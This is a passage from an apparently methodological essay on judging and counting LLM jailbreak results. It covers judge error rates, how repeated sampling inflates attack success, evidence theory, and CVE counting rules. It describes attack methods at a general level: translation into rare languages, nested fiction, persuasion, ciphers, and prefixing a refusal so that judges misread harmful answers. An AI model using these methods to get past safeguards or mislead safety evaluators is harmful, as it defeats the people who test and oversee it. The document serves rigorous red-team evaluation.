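Nguyen and colleagues used three judges. The first counts a response as a success if it contains no phrases from a list of refusals. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third is a language model, Qwen3-30B, which checks whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is. The table gives the share of base requests that each judge counted as broken. The figures for the three attacks combine results from three models, with 150 cases per attack, and the last row comes from a separate test on Llama 2 alone.

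| Test | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| Nested fiction | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Persuasion | 62% | 7% | 53% |
| Plain requests, 100 responses each | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The translation attack translates the request into languages rare in training data, such as Zulu and Guarani, and translates the answers back into English. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases according to the first judge and in four according to the third. The researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses are useless to an attacker, but a search for refusal phrases counts them as successes because they contain no refusal.

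The third judge passed 56 of the nested-fiction cases and the classifier passed none, so the third judge is not consistently the strictest. The disagreement also doesn't show which judge is right. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the third judge against human labels, and Qwen3-30B, which had also written the persuasive versions of the requests, gave them the highest average score of the eight attacks. Some of that score could come from the model favoring the same kind of text as both writer and judge.

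### How often judges are wrong

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six common judges on the same two sets of human-labelled responses. The best judge wrongly counted 5.8 percent of the unsuccessful responses in the first set as successes, and 3.9 percent in the second. On the second set, which leaves out refusals and so consists of harder cases, one of the weaker judges classified 85.5 percent of responses correctly, but only 64.7 percent of those it counted as successes were real ones. Mu cautions that the creators of each set also designed one of the six judges, and may have built the same idea of success into both.

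Missed successes can be as serious as false ones. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four judges with majority human votes on 596 responses. A classifier built for the task recognised 97 percent of the real successes, but about one in six of the responses it marked as successes was not one. Three general language models produced fewer false successes but recognised 6 to 65 percent of the real ones. Adding one sentence of refusal to the start of a harmful response, while leaving the harmful content in place, reversed 39 to 88 percent of these models' verdicts. Such a judge would make a model look safe merely because it begins with a refusal before complying.

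*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the bleakest figures, based on 6,642 human labels of responses from four open models. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, common judges did little better than chance. However, the researchers labelled only responses that another judge had already counted as successes, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result is therefore little evidence of a judge's accuracy over a whole test, but it is much more relevant to reported successes, since some judge has already counted those as successes too.

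Accuracy also depended on the combination of attack and model. One judge correctly assessed 45 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58 percent of a larger Gemma model's. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) likewise warns that a judge's reliability depends on the requests, the model and the attack. The best of the four judges in that study matched people's judgments on 82 percent of responses.

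### A hundred chances to be wrong

The formula for repeated attempts applies to mistakes as well as successes. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 2 percent of unsuccessful responses, independently each time, and a tester draws 100 responses to a request that the model never actually answers. The chance of at least one false success is

$$1-0.98^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

A best-of-100 test would therefore report an ASR of about 87 percent for a model that never failed. If each response instead had a real success probability of 0.001, the true best-of-100 rate would be 9.5 percent. With a judge that also recognised 76 percent of real successes, the reported rate would be about 88 percent, so the test would hardly distinguish this model from one that never failed.

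This affects existence claims too. Kaur's likelihood ratio for "capable" against "incapable" was about $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the false-positive probability of the whole procedure. With one response and this judge, $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and the ratio is 50. With 100 responses, $\varepsilon$ is 0.87 and the ratio is 1.15, which is practically no evidence. Suppose a specialist then reads one of the responses that passed, and would wrongly confirm only one false success in a hundred. Then $\varepsilon$ falls below 0.01 and the ratio rises to about 115, so one careful reading can support A's claim more than thousands of further automated attempts.

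The calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, and they may not be. A judge that misreads every response to 2 percent of requests, and no others, will report false successes on that 2 percent however many attempts the tester makes. Real judges presumably fall between this case and full independence, so a tester has to measure how false successes accumulate instead of relying on the formula.

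The last row of the table shows the combined effect of repeated attempts and judging errors. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 50 plain requests 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open models. All three judges had reported no successes with one response per request, but with 100 they reported success rates of 100, 80 and 50 percent. Some of the responses counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. One of the researchers then checked the responses by hand and counted about 42 percent of requests as successful, though informally and without written criteria.

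Judging errors therefore account for much of the reported 100 percent success rate, but the rate by hand count was still 42 percent. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers unlikely but still possible, so one refusal is weak evidence of safety. They present this as a hypothesis, and it fits the hand count better than the idea that every extra success was an error.

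In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judging errors changed the ranking of the attacks. One attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, with random changes to the characters. It appeared to be the most successful in one comparison, but it came last when the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its judged successes that people confirmed as harmful. It gave the judge more chances to make a mistake than the other attacks did, though nobody had designed it to fool a judge.

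### Checking a success after selection

The most direct check is to run the successful variant again. The tester decides beforehand how many responses to draw and includes all of them in the success rate. The original success should not count towards that rate, because the tester chose the variant partly because of it.

Timm and colleagues retested successful variants in their search for universal jailbreaks. They tried 1,500 variants on each model, first on eight requests in each domain of harm. Variants that succeeded on at least four of the eight went on to 24 new requests, where they again had to succeed on half. Those that passed were then tested on all 72 requests in the domain and had to succeed on at least 75 percent.

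The second stage matters because a large search will turn up some variants that succeed by luck. Suppose 1,000 variants each have a true success rate of 20 percent and the requests are independent. About 56 variants would succeed on at least four of the first eight requests. A report that stopped there could present 56 attacks as working at least half the time, though their true rate is 20 percent. Each has about a one in a thousand chance of succeeding on at least 12 of 24 new requests, so the second stage would probably remove them all.

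A fresh run protects against luck but not against a judge that makes the same mistake every time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several responses that the judge marks as successful for each request, instead of stopping at the first. If a quarter of these responses are real successes, one response gives 25 percent confidence that the request has produced a real success, and ten independent responses give 94 percent. But ten translations of the same request are no better than one, so someone still has to read the responses. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, since they were sometimes almost unanimous and wrong.

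Testers also need to publish how many attempts they made. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and leave its calculation out of their released code. Readers usually can't work out the calculation themselves, because they would need records of individual responses that the testers may not have kept. Nguyen and colleagues recommend saving every prompt and response in order, along with failed calls, retries and the reason each search stopped. This log would show whether A's transcript was the first attempt or the 392nd.

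Comparisons also need matched budgets. If an attack gets 50 responses per request, the baseline should be the plain request sent 50 times under the same settings. Only the difference between the two results is due to the attack. Equal numbers of responses don't guarantee equal effort, because some attacks also use other models to rewrite requests or need heavy computation to search for a string. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest reporting success at several budgets, which would also show any point where one attack overtakes another.

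The judge needs testing on the same kinds of responses it will score. Timm and colleagues had red team members label 600 responses and calculated the judge's error rates separately for each model and domain. The false positive rate was 7.6 percent for chemical weapons and below 3 percent in every other domain. The judge missed 33 percent of real successes in biology but only 11 percent in cybersecurity. If half of all responses in both domains were real successes, the judge would report success rates of about 34 percent in biology and 44 percent in cybersecurity, before any false positives. The miss rates for the two models with many successes were close, at 23.0 and 24.7 percent, so missed successes probably did not distort the comparison between them.

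Human labels also have limits. Timm and colleagues re-examined the cases in which the judge and the first labeller disagreed, but this can't catch a mistake that both made. Their labellers also checked whether an answer was specific enough for a specialist to assess, but didn't establish that it was correct. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions wouldn't work. A judge that matches those labels perfectly can measure how often a model complies, but its verdict doesn't establish whether A's transcript contains a working recipe.

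## When agreement among several attacks adds support

Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, imagines someone stepping on several bathroom scales from different manufacturers, all of which show 300 pounds. Any one scale might be faulty, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if several unrelated faults produced the same wrong figure, so the sensible conclusion is that the person weighs 300 pounds. Harris points out that this argument depends on having no reason to think the scales share a fault. If they all came from one bad batch, their agreement would be very weak evidence of the person's weight.

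The variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy of science holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than less varied evidence. It used to be uncontroversial, and John Earman called it a "truism of scientific methodology" in 1992 (quoted in Landes, 2020, *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*). Since then, philosophers have worked through the probabilities and found exceptions. Some of these apply to red teaming, because attacks that look very different are often scored by the same judge.

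One verified success is enough to support Tester A's claim that the model can produce the forbidden output. Agreement among attacks matters for broader claims, such as that the model is generally vulnerable to harmful requests set in fiction.

### Why independent results multiply

Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the weakness is real, and let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be successes by two different attacks. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, assume that each success supports $H$ by itself and add two conditions:

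$$P(E_1 \text{ and } E_2 \mid H) = P(E_1 \mid H)\,P(E_2 \mid H),$$

$$P(E_1 \text{ and } E_2 \mid \text{not } H) = P(E_1 \mid \text{not } H)\,P(E_2 \mid \text{not } H).$$

Dividing the first equation by the second gives

$$\Lambda(E_1 \text{ and } E_2) = \Lambda(E_1)\,\Lambda(E_2).$$

If two attacks are independent and each is more likely to succeed when a weakness is real, two successes are stronger evidence of the weakness than one. Suppose each attack succeeds with probability 0.8 if the weakness is real and 0.05 if it is not. One success then has a likelihood ratio of 16, and two have a ratio of 256. If the odds that the weakness is real start at 1 to 4, they rise to 4 to 1 after the first success and 64 to 1 after the second.

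The two conditions together are called conditional independence: if a tester already knew whether the weakness was real, the first result would not help predict the second. A tester who doesn't know this should still expect the results to be correlated. Starting from even odds that the weakness is real, the tester should give the first attack a 42.5 percent chance of success and, if it succeeds, the second a 76 percent chance. This doesn't violate the conditions, because the whole increase comes from the first success making the weakness more probable.

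### Different methods can share a weak point

Stegenga and Menon argue that two results aren't guaranteed to be conditionally independent just because the methods behind them rely on different materials, theories or assumptions. They call this difference between methods ontic independence, and point out that it can be hard to tell whether methods really have it.

In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists believed they had found a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it under both electron and light microscopes, and in cells fixed in several ways. Most biologists now think preparing the samples created the structure. According to Stegenga and Menon, the apparently varied evidence relied on a shared preparation technique, so the agreement between microscopes did little to show that mesosomes existed in living cells.

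Tests that share a weak point can support a true conclusion, but they are weaker evidence than unrelated tests would be. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues gave six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could turn one type of bacteria into another. They included chemical analysis, the effects of enzymes, and the absorption of ultraviolet light. Critics replied that all six tests used material purified in the same way, which might have contained up to 5 percent undetected protein. Avery's team was right about DNA, but the same impurity could have affected all six tests.

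The judge can be a similar weak point in a red-team test. A translation attack and a nested-fiction attack have little in common, but if a search for refusal phrases scores both, each may appear to succeed only because the response contains no refusal.

Stegenga and Menon also invented a murder case in which two clues conflict even though the tests behind them have nothing in common. Half of the suspects come from La Jolla, and the detective learns that the murderer has blond hair and type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60 percent have blond hair and 60 percent have type A blood. Among the others, both figures are 40 percent. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50 to 60 percent. But only 20 percent of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40 percent of the others. Together, the clues lower the probability to 33 percent, because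 their joint likelihood ratio is 0.5 rather than the 2.25 that multiplying their separate ratios (1.5 × 1.5) would give.

Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived and don't suggest that such reversals are common. They argue more broadly that conditional independence is hard to verify. A tester would have to know how often the attacks succeed together, both when the weakness is real and when it is not, and can't learn this from a list of differences between the attacks.

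### A judge that might be broken

A simple calculation shows how much damage one shared weak point can do. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the judge is broken and passes every response. If the judge works, each variant succeeds with probability 0.8 when the weakness is real and 0.05 when it is not, independently of the others. The likelihood ratio for $k$ successes out of $k$ variants is

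$$\Lambda_k = \frac{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8^k}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.05^k}.$$

The table compares this with $16^k$, the ratio for a tester who ignores the possibility of a broken judge. The last two columns assume even odds beforehand that the weakness is real.

| Successes | Ratio ignoring a broken judge | Actual ratio | Probability the weakness is real | Probability the judge is broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
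| 1 of 1 | 16 | 5.7 | 85% | 21% |
| 2 of 2 | 256 | 6.6 | 87% | 26% |
| 3 of 3 | 4,096 | 5.6 | 85% | 30% |
| 5 of 5 | about 1 million | 3.9 | 80% | 40% |
| 10 of 10 | about 1 trillion | 2.0 | 66% | 67% |

The second success helps a little because, without a real weakness, a working judge would pass two variants out of two only once in 400 tests. That leaves a real weakness and a broken judge as the only serious explanations. A real weakness produces ten successes out of ten only 11 percent of the time, while a broken judge produces them every time, so each further success favours the broken judge. If the streak continued long enough, the ratio would fall almost to 1, and the tester would have learned that the judge is broken but nothing about whether the weakness is real.

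The ratio also can't exceed 10, however many attacks succeed, because the numerator can't exceed 1 and the denominator can't fall below 0.1. Reducing the chance of a broken judge is much more effective than adding variants. If that chance were 1 percent, two successes would give a ratio of 52.

A failure can make the evidence stronger. A judge that passes everything can't produce nine successes and one failure, so that result would rule out such a judge and give a ratio of about 14 billion. The ratio is that large because of the assumption that a broken judge never rejects anything. If a broken judge instead passes 90 percent of responses at random, the ratio is 3.8 for ten successes out of ten, 7.2 for nine, 15 for eight and 33 for seven. Tester B's 140 failures also rule out a judge that passes everything, but not one that passes every response of a certain kind.

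Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police line-ups. In the experiments that supplied their error rates, witnesses missed the culprit 48 percent of the time and would pick a particular innocent suspect about 13 percent of the time. They added a small chance that the whole line-up is biased, so that 90 percent of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. If 1 in 100 line-ups is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50 to 95 percent. If 1 in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five unanimous witnesses and is lower with ten than with three. Gunn and colleagues argue that ancient Jewish law had a sound basis for acquitting a defendant whom the judges unanimously condemned to death.

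A blog post also titled *Too good to be true* calls Gunn and colleagues' conclusions mostly reasonable but a bit exaggerated, and suggests that the line-up result may depend heavily on an assumption of independence. It does, since confidence falls only because unanimity is improbable among independent witnesses who often make mistakes. In the broken-judge calculation, if a real weakness made every variant succeed, the ratio would rise towards 10 and stay there. Variants from one family may also succeed together, which makes a perfect score less surprising. Gunn and colleagues add that if the faulty process still has some accuracy, confidence falls at first but eventually rises again. A perfect score is therefore suspicious when we would expect a real weakness to produce some failures.

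### A second judge, or a second verdict from the first

The best-known objection to the variety-of-evidence thesis is a case where sharing a judge helps. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) consider an instrument that is either perfectly reliable or completely random, without the user knowing which. They ask whether a second positive result adds more support if it comes from the same instrument or from a new one.

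Suppose a judge has a 20 percent chance of being perfectly reliable and otherwise passes 20 percent of responses at random. It passes a harmful response twice with probability $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2^2 = 0.232$ and a harmless one twice with probability $0.8 \times 0.2^2 = 0.032$, so two passes have a likelihood ratio of 7.25. If two separate judges have the same chances, each passes a harmful response with probability 0.36 and a harmless one with probability 0.16. Two passes then have a lower ratio of $(0.36/0.16)^2$, or about 5.1.

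The single judge can provide stronger evidence because a random judge would seldom pass a response twice, so the second pass makes it more likely that the judge is reliable. If $r$ is the chance that a judge is reliable and $a$ is the chance that a random judge passes a response, the single judge is better only when $(1-r)(1-a)$ is greater than one half. The judge must therefore be more likely random than reliable, and a random judge must pass fewer than half of responses.

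Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable sources in science seldom behave randomly. An economist who runs the same flawed calculation twice on the same data gets the same answer both times. Claveau therefore assumes that an unreliable source is systematically biased, always giving a positive result or always giving a negative one. With the figures above, a second pass from the same judge then leaves the ratio at 2.25, while two judges still give 5.1. Under Claveau's assumption, two fully independent sources are better than one whatever the probabilities.

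Claveau's assumption fits many automated judges well. A search for refusal phrases always returns the same verdict on the same text. A language model that samples its verdict is partly random, but it may also consistently misclassify one kind of response, and repeating the question wouldn't correct that error.

Red teams change the attack more often than the judge. Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* distinguishes variety in the sources of evidence from variety in the consequences tested. Here, a source corresponds to a judge, and a consequence of the weakness might be that a particular attack works. The distinction matters in one of their examples, where a source has a 75 percent chance of being reliable and about an 8 percent chance of being biased towards positive results. Each consequence holds 33 percent of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1 percent of the time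 if it is false. The first positive result raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50 to 79 percent. A second positive result from the same source, about a different consequence, lowers it to 67 percent, while the probability that the source is biased towards positive results rises from 8 percent to 39 percent after the first result and 67 percent after the second.

The broken-judge calculation has the same structure, with one judge and several attacks. If the second result had come from a separate source with the same chances, the probability would have risen to 93 percent. Claveau and Grenier prove that, with systematically biased sources, two independent sources always confirm more strongly than one shared source. But testing a different consequence is not always better than retesting the first, and they conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". For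 a red team, then, a new judge is a safer way to add variety than a new attack scored by the same judge.

Their conclusion also rests on cases in which sources are only partly independent. Language-model judges are probably like this, since they may have learned from much of the same text. Claveau had already found that a small increase in independence could weaken confirmation, though only when each source was at least 82 percent likely to be unreliable. Landes replies that this result comes from a flaw in Claveau's measure of partial independence, which can produce negative probabilities. In one case, it gives a probability of about minus 0.32 percent that one source is reliable while the other is biased towards negative results. When Landes instead takes a weighted average of the fully shared and fully independent cases, Claveau's exceptions disappear.

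This repair is convincing, but it does not affect the drop from 79 to 67 percent, because that example involves a fully shared source and needs no measure of partial independence. It also does not remove Bovens and Hartmann's original exceptions. Landes and Barbara Osimani found further exceptions when they allowed even reliable sources to make mistakes. In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, they conclude that what agreement shows depends on how one models unreliability.

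Some of these exceptions are small. Suppose a strict judge correctly passes 50 percent of harmful responses and wrongly passes 10 percent of the others, while a lenient judge passes 95 percent and 15 percent. If a judge is equally likely to be strict or lenient, two passes from one judge have a likelihood ratio of 35.5, and two passes from separate judges have a ratio of 33.6. A red team would lose little by choosing separate judges, whereas relying on a single broken judge could be disastrous.

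A second judge adds less support the more likely the two are to fail together. In the broken-judge calculation, two successes had a ratio of 6.6. Suppose a second judge, with its own 10 percent chance of being broken, also passes both responses. If the judges fail independently, the chance that both are broken is 1 percent, and the ratio rises to 52 (assuming that working judges agree). If the second is broken half the time when the first is, the ratio is only about 13. That is still much better than running eight more successful variants past the original judge, which would lower the ratio to 2.0.

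### What a new test has to rule out

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that independence does not explain the value of varied evidence. His main example begins in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. Brown first suspected that the cause was peculiar to that pollen, but other pollens moved too. To test whether the cause was a force in living matter, he tried powdered minerals, and they also moved. Later experimenters varied the liquid, the container and the lighting. By the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin could argue that the motion came from the liquid itself, as Einstein's molecular theory implied.

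Many of these experiments were nearly identical, so they could easily have shared a fault. They were useful because each differed from the earlier ones in a way that could rule out a particular explanation. On Schupbach's account, a new test adds support when the favoured hypothesis predicts that the result will appear again and a remaining rival explanation predicts that it won't. If the result appears, the test eliminates the rival.

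The broken-judge example shows the difference this makes. After two successes, starting from even odds, the possible explanations have these probabilities:

- The weakness is real and the judge works: 74.0 percent.
- The weakness is real, but the judge is broken: 12.8 percent.
- There is no weakness and the judge is broken: 12.8 percent.
- There is no weakness, the judge works and both successes were flukes: 0.3 percent.

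The total probability that the weakness is real is about 87 percent, and a third successful variant lowers it to 85. Suppose the tester instead runs an easy check by giving the judge a plain refusal to score. A broken judge would pass the refusal. If the judge correctly rejects it, both broken-judge explanations are ruled out and the probability of a real weakness rises to 99.6 percent, higher than any number of further successes could raise it.

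A broken judge and a real weakness can exist together, so when the rejected refusal rules out a broken judge, it also rules out one way the weakness could have been real. Schupbach discusses such compatible rival explanations. But a broken judge would explain the recorded successes by itself, so they provide little reason to believe in the weakness until that explanation is ruled out.

A test adds more support when the rival explanation it rules out was plausible and fit the earlier results. It adds almost nothing if nobody had reason to believe that explanation or if earlier tests had already ruled it out. For example, after nine rewordings of an attack have succeeded, a tenth success adds little evidence against the idea that only one exact phrase works.

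Stegenga and Menon agree with Schupbach that conditional independence provides less support than many philosophers have claimed, but they defend it as a good account of one kind of varied evidence. The two approaches are compatible in this example. Once the judge has rejected the refusal, the successes are independent given $H$, and their combined likelihood ratio is again 256. Eliminating a shared fault is one way to justify multiplying the ratios.

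The formal version of Schupbach's account assumes that an attack would almost never succeed if the rival hypothesis were true, so a single success can eliminate that hypothesis. Language models sample their words at random, so an attack may occasionally succeed even if the rival hypothesis is true. If a variant of the attack has an 80 percent chance of success under the favoured hypothesis and a 10 percent chance under the rival, one success shifts the odds by a factor of eight towards the favoured hypothesis, and the tester may need several successes to rule out the rival.

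The other limit is that the favoured hypothesis has to include the claim that the judge was right. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts that Schupbach's account fits some experimental cases but doubts that it extends to most agreement among scientific simulations. One of her arguments also applies to judges. A person's weight explains the reading on a scale only if the scale works. In the same way, a weakness in a model explains a recorded success only if the judge was right to count it as a success, so checking the judge is part of testing the hypothesis.

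### Rival explanations of a successful attack

Suppose a red team reports that setting a harmful request in a story makes a model answer it. The table lists other explanations for the first recorded success and a test that could rule out each one.

| Rival explanation | Useful test | Result that counts against the rival |
|---|---|---|
| The success was a rare random draw | Resend the same variant several times with the same settings | It succeeds repeatedly |
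| The judge passes anything that lacks a refusal | Have the judge score harmless, garbled and off-topic responses | The judge rejects them |
| The judge mistakes confident writing for harmful help | Ask a specialist to read the response | The specialist confirms that the content is dangerous |
| The model would have answered without the attack | Send the plain request equally often | The model refuses |
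| The model only repeated material from the input | Compare the response with the input | The response adds dangerous material |
| Only this exact wording works | Reword the story but keep the technique | The new version succeeds |
| Unusual settings caused the success | Use the settings that ordinary users have | The attack still succeeds |
| The story avoided words that trigger refusals | Put those words back into the story | The attack still succeeds |

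The last row shows why a new variant can be useless even if it looks original. Another story without the trigger words would probably succeed whether the fictional setting or the missing words caused the first success, so its likelihood ratio between the two explanations would be close to 1, however different the plot. A story that includes the words might succeed 80 percent of the time if fiction is the cause and 10 percent if the missing words are, so a success would favour fiction by 8 to 1. The tester could also send the request with neither the story nor the trigger words. If the model answered, the missing words would become the more likely explanation.

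A second automated judge helps with the second and third rows only if it works differently from the first. Two searches for refusal phrases would both pass the same garbled response. Two language models might both overrate a confidently written response, which is why the third row calls for a specialist.

By this standard, Tester B spent 200 probes inefficiently. Rewording each attack ten times tests whether only one wording works, and using 20 attacks tests whether the result depends on one technique. Neither helps if the judge counts every response without a refusal as a success, or if the model would have answered the plain requests anyway. B could have used five rewordings of each attack and spent the other 100 probes on plain requests. B could also have had the judge score a set of known failures, which requires no further probes. Tester A could rule out several rival explanations with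 even less effort, by resending the variant, sending the plain request and paying a specialist to read the transcript.

No such table is complete. Schupbach's *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* criticizes an earlier eliminative account by the philosopher Paul Horwich for assuming that the listed hypotheses cover every possibility. *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning* (2026) describes influential arguments by elimination that failed because of alternatives their proponents could not have foreseen. A tester might not think to list the possibility that a model merely translates the request back into English, as happened in Nguyen and colleagues' test. Reading a random sample of the successes is therefore worthwhile even after every listed rival has been ruled out.

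## When two attacks count as two findings

Tester B counted 60 successes among rewordings of 20 attacks. A developer reading that result could count 60 problems, 20 or one. The count affects what a bug bounty pays, how much repair work remains and how the model compares with its rivals.

How jailbreaks are counted also affects how severe each one looks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* lists breadth, the number of distinct offensive tasks that a technique makes possible, as one of four criteria in Anthropic's draft severity scale. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a rating that also includes scope. Forty narrow jailbreaks would each score low on breadth, but a developer who treated them as one would have to give it a high score. Somebody therefore has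 to decide what counts as one jailbreak before grading it.

### Five ways to tell attacks apart

The simplest rule is to count two attacks as separate findings whenever their wording differs. Anyone who applies this rule to the same attacks will get the same count, but a language model can reword an attack thousands of times, so the count mostly measures the tester's effort.

Counting by technique gives one finding per attack family. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers to disguise the input and output. The other nine used techniques such as role-play or adding strings of characters to the request. The 19 could count as one technique or several, depending on how different two ciphers must be to count separately. Some of the 28 also combined strategies, so they belong to more than one family.

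Counting by fix means treating two attacks as separate findings if the developer can stop either one without stopping the other. This suits a team planning repairs, and software security uses a similar test.

By another criterion, two attacks are the same if they disrupt the model's processing in the same way, for instance by weakening the internal signal that normally leads to a refusal. This criterion is the closest of the five to counting causes, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers seldom have.

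The remaining criterion is which base requests an attack breaks. In the test by Maple and colleagues, adding the eight weaker variants to the best one raised the share of base requests broken by only 18 percentage points. This count measures what an attacker gains from a further attack, but not whether one repair would stop both attacks.

### Four cases and the counts they give

Suppose four red teams, each testing a different model, report the following:

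- One team translates a fictional scene into four languages, and all four versions break the same base requests.
- Another finds that a fictional scene and a false claim of authority break the same base requests. A filter on the model's output stops both.
- A third team sets a request in a fictional scene and also writes it in cipher. Either disguise would have worked alone, so the developer has to train the model against each.
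- The last team has forty attacks from ten families. Half of them break requests about chemical weapons and half break requests about cyberattacks. One round of retraining stops all forty.

| Case | Wording | Technique | Fix | Effect inside the model | Requests opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scene, four languages | 4 | 1 or 2 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | 1 |
| Two techniques, one filter | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
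| One attack, two repairs | 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Forty attacks, one retraining | 40 | 10 | 1 | 1 to 40 | 2 |

The four cases contain 47 findings if counted by wording, 14 to 16 by technique, five to eight by fix, and five by requests opened. The last two totals are close only by chance, since the counts by fix and by requests opened differ in the third and fourth cases.

In the translation case, the count by fix depends on which fix the developer chooses. If each language needs its own filter, the four versions count as four findings. A single filter that first translates everything into English might stop them all, which would make them one finding. The count by technique is also debatable, because translation into a rare language is itself an attack.

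The output filter in the second case stops both techniques without changing the model. Both would still work on the same model without the filter, so a developer might reasonably count them as one problem in the product but two in the model.

The attack with two disguises is a single success, but it involves two weaknesses. The tester would discover this only by trying each disguise alone. If the attack had needed both disguises at once, repairing the model against either one would have stopped it, and it would make more sense to count one weakness.

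The forty attacks are the hardest to count. One training run stopped them all, which does not show that they had one cause, because retraining can change a very large number of a model's parameters at once and the training examples may have taught the model to resist each attack separately.

### How software security counts

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives publicly disclosed software vulnerabilities identifiers so that people know they are discussing the same flaw. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the identifiers, and many of these organisations make the affected products. The current rules, *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on August 25, 2026.

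The CVE programme used to count partly by type of vulnerability, defined as the form of attack plus the mistake that allowed it. Two flaws of the same type in the same version of a product shared an identifier. This resembles counting jailbreaks by technique, and it had similar problems. HSSEDI's *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, explains that security experts had not agreed whether to define a type by cause, impact or form of attack. Identifying the type also took extensive research. HSSEDI proposed asking whether developers could fix the flaws independently, and expected this to cut processing time by about 10 percent.

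The main test is now whether the vulnerabilities can be fixed independently. Under rule 4.1.9, numbering authorities are to consider this when deciding whether vulnerabilities are separate, and under rule 4.2.11 they are to give independently fixable vulnerabilities different identifiers. The test is harder to apply to a trained model because the count depends on how broad the fix is. A developer can usually build a filter that stops only one variant, which would make nearly every variant a separate finding, but a sufficiently broad filter would make them all one finding.

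Rule 4.2.12 recommends a single identifier when a numbering authority can't tell whether two issues are independently fixable. The method that HSSEDI wanted to replace instead gave each reported vulnerability its own identifier when analysts couldn't apply the other criteria. With a trained model, it is usually unclear whether two issues can be fixed independently, so B's 60 successes would probably get one identifier. That is a sensible default for a catalogue that tries to avoid duplicates and allows authorities to split an entry later, but it doesn't measure how many weaknesses the model has.

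The rules on interdependent flaws fit jailbreaks better. In the CVE Program's example, a program writes past the end of its reserved memory only when a calculation has exceeded the largest number the program can store. Under rule 4.1.10 these two conditions are one vulnerability, and rule 4.2.15 forbids a second identifier for a vulnerability that depends entirely on another. A jailbreak that needs both a cipher and a fictional scene would likewise be one finding. A tester can check whether it needs both by removing each in turn, which requires no access to the model's internals.

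Under Rule 4.2.13, a flaw that appears in several products gets one identifier if the products are vulnerable because they share code. If they don't share the code, or if nobody is sure, each product should get its own. Ten applications that run the same model would therefore share an identifier for a weakness in that model. Two models that different companies trained independently would get separate identifiers, even if similar training data had caused both failures. The rules don't explain whether models adapted from the same open model still count as sharing code. Such models inherit much of the original's behaviour, but further training may have altered every parameter slightly.

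A related rule, 4.2.14, covers a product that is vulnerable because it uses another product's functions. If there is a secure way to use those functions, each product known to use them insecurely gets its own identifier. If there is no secure way, one identifier covers them all. For applications built on a language model, the number of identifiers therefore depends on whether there is a secure way to use a jailbreakable model. NVIDIA argues that CVE identifiers should generally apply to applications and frameworks instead of models. It regards susceptibility to attack as a statistical property of models that application designers have to allow for. On that view, if ten applications use the same model insecurely, each could get its own identifier without the model getting one.

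Rule 4.1.6 may exclude most jailbreaks. It recommends against treating the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability. It mentions exceptions for fundamentally ineffective techniques and specific implementation flaws. A classifier that looks for dangerous conversations is an imperfect detector, so an attack that slips past it would normally not count as a vulnerability, however harmful the output. If the classifier skipped all text inside images because of a programming error, that error could count.

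It is less clear whether the rule covers a model's own trained refusals. Like a detector, they sometimes fail, and nobody expects them to be perfect. But the programme counts behaviour as a vulnerability if it lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy, and a developer who publishes a rule that no user can override has arguably stated one. Both readings are defensible, and the rules leave hard cases, including the meaning of "independently fixable", to the numbering authority's judgment.

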